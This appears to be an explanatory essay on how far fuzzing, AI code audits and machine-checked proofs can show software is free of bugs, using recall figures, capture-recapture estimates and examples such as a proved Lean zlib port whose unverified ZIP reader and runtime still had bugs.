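By a rough statistical rule, if something hasn't happened in *n* independent tries, its chance per try is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here the limit is 3 in 10 million, about 1,300 times the true chance of hitting the empty tray. The fuzzer would need about 13 billion clean runs to lower the limit to the true chance, and by then it would probably have hit the bug.

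### Measuring a reader on known bugs

An audit by reading doesn't draw inputs at random, so it has no count of things seen once. The closest equivalent is the number of findings that appear in only one of many runs of the same AI auditor. When GPT-5 mini judged the same candidates ten times, 55 of its 243 findings appeared in only one run, an average of 5.5 per run. An eleventh run would probably have added about five more.

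But this only predicts what the same model would report if it tried again, and runs that agree can all miss the same bug. In Semgrep's test, Claude Opus 4.6 read the file with OpenBSD's 27-year-old bug eight times and never picked the right function as the main problem.

A better measure is recall, the share of the bugs present that a method finds. Researchers can measure it on past bugs, as Anthropic did with 21 logic bugs. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of them by reading the source code, a recall of 71%. Suppose there is an even chance that a piece of code contains one bug of this kind, and that the auditor raises no false alarms. After a clean report, the chance that the bug is there is

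(0.5 × 0.29) ÷ (0.5 × 0.29 + 0.5) ≈ 0.22,

or 22%. The same calculation for other levels of recall gives:

| Recall | Measured on | Chance of a bug after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 13 fuzzers together, 112 bugs in Magma | 38% |
| 52% | Claude Mythos 5, 21 logic bugs | 32% |
| 71% | Claude Mythos 5.2, 21 logic bugs | 22% |
| 95% | Invented | 5% |

The bugs in Magma are mostly memory errors, so the first row isn't a fair comparison with the next two. The table does show that the chance of a remaining bug falls slowly as recall rises. Doubling recall from 38% to 76% would only halve that chance.

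A clean report is much better evidence against many bugs than against a single one. If a program contained ten bugs, and the auditor had a 71% chance of finding each one independently, all ten would escape about once in 276,000 audits. In practice, misses tend to go together, because an auditor who doesn't understand what a token allowance is for may miss every bug in the allowance code.

The 71% is also uncertain, because with only 21 bugs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 86%. It probably overstates the model's ability, since the grader could compare against the repaired program. In a real audit, the model would have to identify which of its inputs had produced a wrong answer.

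Planted bugs avoid the problem that a model may have read about past bugs in training. They can also test the audit in question. If a developer hides ten bugs in the code and the auditor finds eight of them and nothing else, that is stronger evidence that the rest of the code is sound than if it had found only two. But people plant the mistakes they can think of, and few would think of a bug triggered by a frame with 65,536 slices.

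A project can also test an auditor by providing last year's version of the code and counting how many of the bugs fixed since then the auditor reports. These are real mistakes made by the project's own programmers, but they include only the ones that somebody eventually found.

### Two auditors and the bugs that neither found

Ecologists have another method for counting animals they haven't seen. Suppose someone catches 50 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back, then catches 40 the next day and sees marks on 10. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the 50 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the pond, which makes 200 fish. This is capture-recapture, and it works the same way for two auditors, A and B:

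total bugs ≈ (bugs A found × bugs B found) ÷ bugs both found

In the six-month comparison on V8, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37. The answer then depends on how many they shared:

| Overlap, as a share of the combined list | Found by both | Found by either | Estimated total | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 66 | About 100 | About 35 |
| 60% | 31 | 51 | About 54 | About 3 |

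So the two systems may have missed a third of the vulnerabilities or hardly any. The 60% comes from Groß's separate experiments, so applying it to these two lists is hypothetical. The summary of the comparison also leaves unclear what the 25% is a share of. If it is a quarter of Fuzzilli's 37, the lists shared only about nine bugs and the estimated total rises to 180.

The formula assumes that the two methods find bugs independently, but a bug that is easy for one to find is usually easy for the other, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each of two auditors finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 45. They share 32 of the easy bugs and perhaps one of the hard ones, so the formula gives 45 × 45 ÷ 33, or about 61. The other 39 bugs are nearly all hard.

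Other errors push the estimate up. The count of shared bugs is too small if Fuzzilli's bugs are fixed before the other system can find them, or if nobody notices that two reports describe the same bug. V8 also gets new code every day, while the method assumes that the set of bugs stays fixed. And since both systems confirm bugs with much the same crash checks, the estimate leaves out logic errors that don't trigger those checks.

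Capture-recapture can use more than two lists. In Echo's test, three models reported 121 distinct issues, of which 100 appeared on one list and 20 on two. The formula that estimated the fuzzer's missing paths gives 100² ÷ 40 = 250, and the version for three lists reduces this by a third, to 167. The total would then be about 290, so the three models would have missed more than half. However, any false alarms inflate the number of issues seen once. If half of the 100 single reports were wrong, the models would have found 71 of about 113 real issues.

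When an auditor finds nothing, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate. Earlier audits can still help, because the bugs one auditor found can be used to measure the other's recall. Fuzzilli reported 37 vulnerabilities in V8. Big Sleep also found about 16 of them under the first assumption and 31 under the second, a recall of 43% or 84%. If a change to V8 had a 50% chance of containing one such bug, a clean report from Big Sleep would lower that chance to 36% or 14%.

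### What a proof covers

A proof covers every input within its stated bounds, including those nobody would think to test. Suppose the packing line's programmers fix the empty-tray bug by returning early whenever the weight is 350,000 milligrams or less. Line 6 then runs only if the weight is at least 350,001, so the divisor is at least 1. This argument covers all 4.3 billion possible weights. Before the fix, the proof would have failed at exactly 350,000, where the divisor is zero.

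Loops need one more step. The prover states a condition that is true before the first pass and shows that each pass keeps it true, so it holds after any number of passes. For FFmpeg's decoder, the condition could be that the slice counter is below 65,535. It is true at the start, but adding 1 keeps it true only if something stops the counter before the limit, and nothing did before the 2026 fix. The proof fails at that step, so nobody has to run 65,536 passes to find the problem.

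Proving properties of code used to be far too laborious for ordinary software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C whose proof took years of expert work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports on a collaboration with Theorem in which Claude proved properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026).

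The libraries were all in OSS-Fuzz, so they already had fuzz harnesses. A harness implies that the program can take any input without crashing. For 239 harnesses, Claude turned this into a precise statement that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a program that checks each logical step, accepted them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

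The work exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was an underflow (a number dropping below its permitted minimum) in a decompressor. Triggering it takes about 20 MB of input, 20 times as much as the fuzzer AFL++ generates by default.

In another test, random testing missed five of seven planted bugs, and proof missed none. A sound checker can't accept a proof of a false statement, so the second result tests whether the statement and the model of the machine are strict enough for those seven bugs to violate them. It isn't a recall figure like the ones for readers. The test was small, but a badly written statement could have failed it.

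When no proof is found, the code may have a bug, or the proof may just be too hard. Anthropic is publishing the statements it could not prove, and for those libraries the failed attempt is not evidence of safety.

### What falls outside the proof

The guarantee applies to one harness at a time and to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, Linux, a fixed amount of memory and a single thread. The table shows what can be inferred from these conditions about how such a proof would have handled some of the earlier bugs, if a harness had reached them.

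| Bug | Ruled out by a no-crash proof? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parser, empty tray | No | A RISC-V processor doesn't crash when it divides by zero, but returns −1 |
| FFmpeg, slice collision | Yes | The number of passes doesn't matter |
| Poppler, counter that fills in 12 hours | Yes, in principle | The file is 3.1 KB, and a proof doesn't have to wait |
| libxml2, overlong name | No | It needs over 2 GB of input |
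| FFmpeg, races between slices | No | The model has one thread |
| Parser, fragile item | No | The function exits normally with a wrong number |

A proof covers only the code that its harness runs. GStreamer's two harnesses covered about 19% of its code, so proving both would leave the rest unexamined.

The processor also matters. Most laptops and servers use x86 chips, where the empty-tray division would crash, and the compiler produces different machine code for them. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, calls x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V and presents a proof that covers the execution of an entire x86 program under Linux. Proofs about compiled code do not depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

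Proofs can also show more than that code won't crash. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. A computer checks the 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust about 26,000 lines that state what is to be proved and describe the processor. That is a lot to review, and a mistake there could make the whole proof worthless.

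Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, describe two kinds of possible mistake, one of which is a formal model that doesn't match the code. For example, when researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it wrote more or less the textbook version of the algorithm. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Descriptions by leading AI models were almost always valid as formal language, but matched the real code only about 46% of the time.

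The statement may also fail to capture what people wanted. One tool formalised the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). It declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A proof about a program could go wrong in the same way if it assumes something that no real input satisfies.

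Testing can check whether a formal model of a program matches its code. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 agents copy functions from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The agents ran each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By November, 4,071 functions had passed review by a second agent, and the work had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reported bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

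The details of the Lean copy matter because Lean's ordinary integers have no maximum and C's do. In one function, the copy explicitly wraps arithmetic around at 2^64, as C does. If the agent had left that out, the proofs would have been about a program without integer overflows. A few tens of thousands of random inputs would probably not have revealed the difference, for the same reason that they would not hit the empty tray.

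### A proved program with two bugs

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB returns the original. On its own, this is a weak requirement, because a program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a damaged or malicious file that the compressor would never have written. Lean-zip's proofs also cover the compression format, so together they guarantee more than this theorem does.

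*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an audit of a program verified in Lean. The experimenter deleted the theorems and documentation so they wouldn't discourage the auditor, a Claude agent with AFL++ and several sanitizers. Sixteen fuzzers ran the code about 105.8 million times in 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

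One bug was in the part of the program that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. It accepted the stated size of a file's contents without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the file's real size.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To reserve memory for an array, the runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size. For a request close to 2^64, the sum wrapped around to a very small number, so the runtime reserved a tiny buffer and the program wrote past its end. Every version of Lean up to that point had the bug. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime was correct, so further proofs in Lean would not have exposed it.

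In 2011, researchers got a similar result when they used random programs from Csmith to test CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved parts of it correct. They found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.
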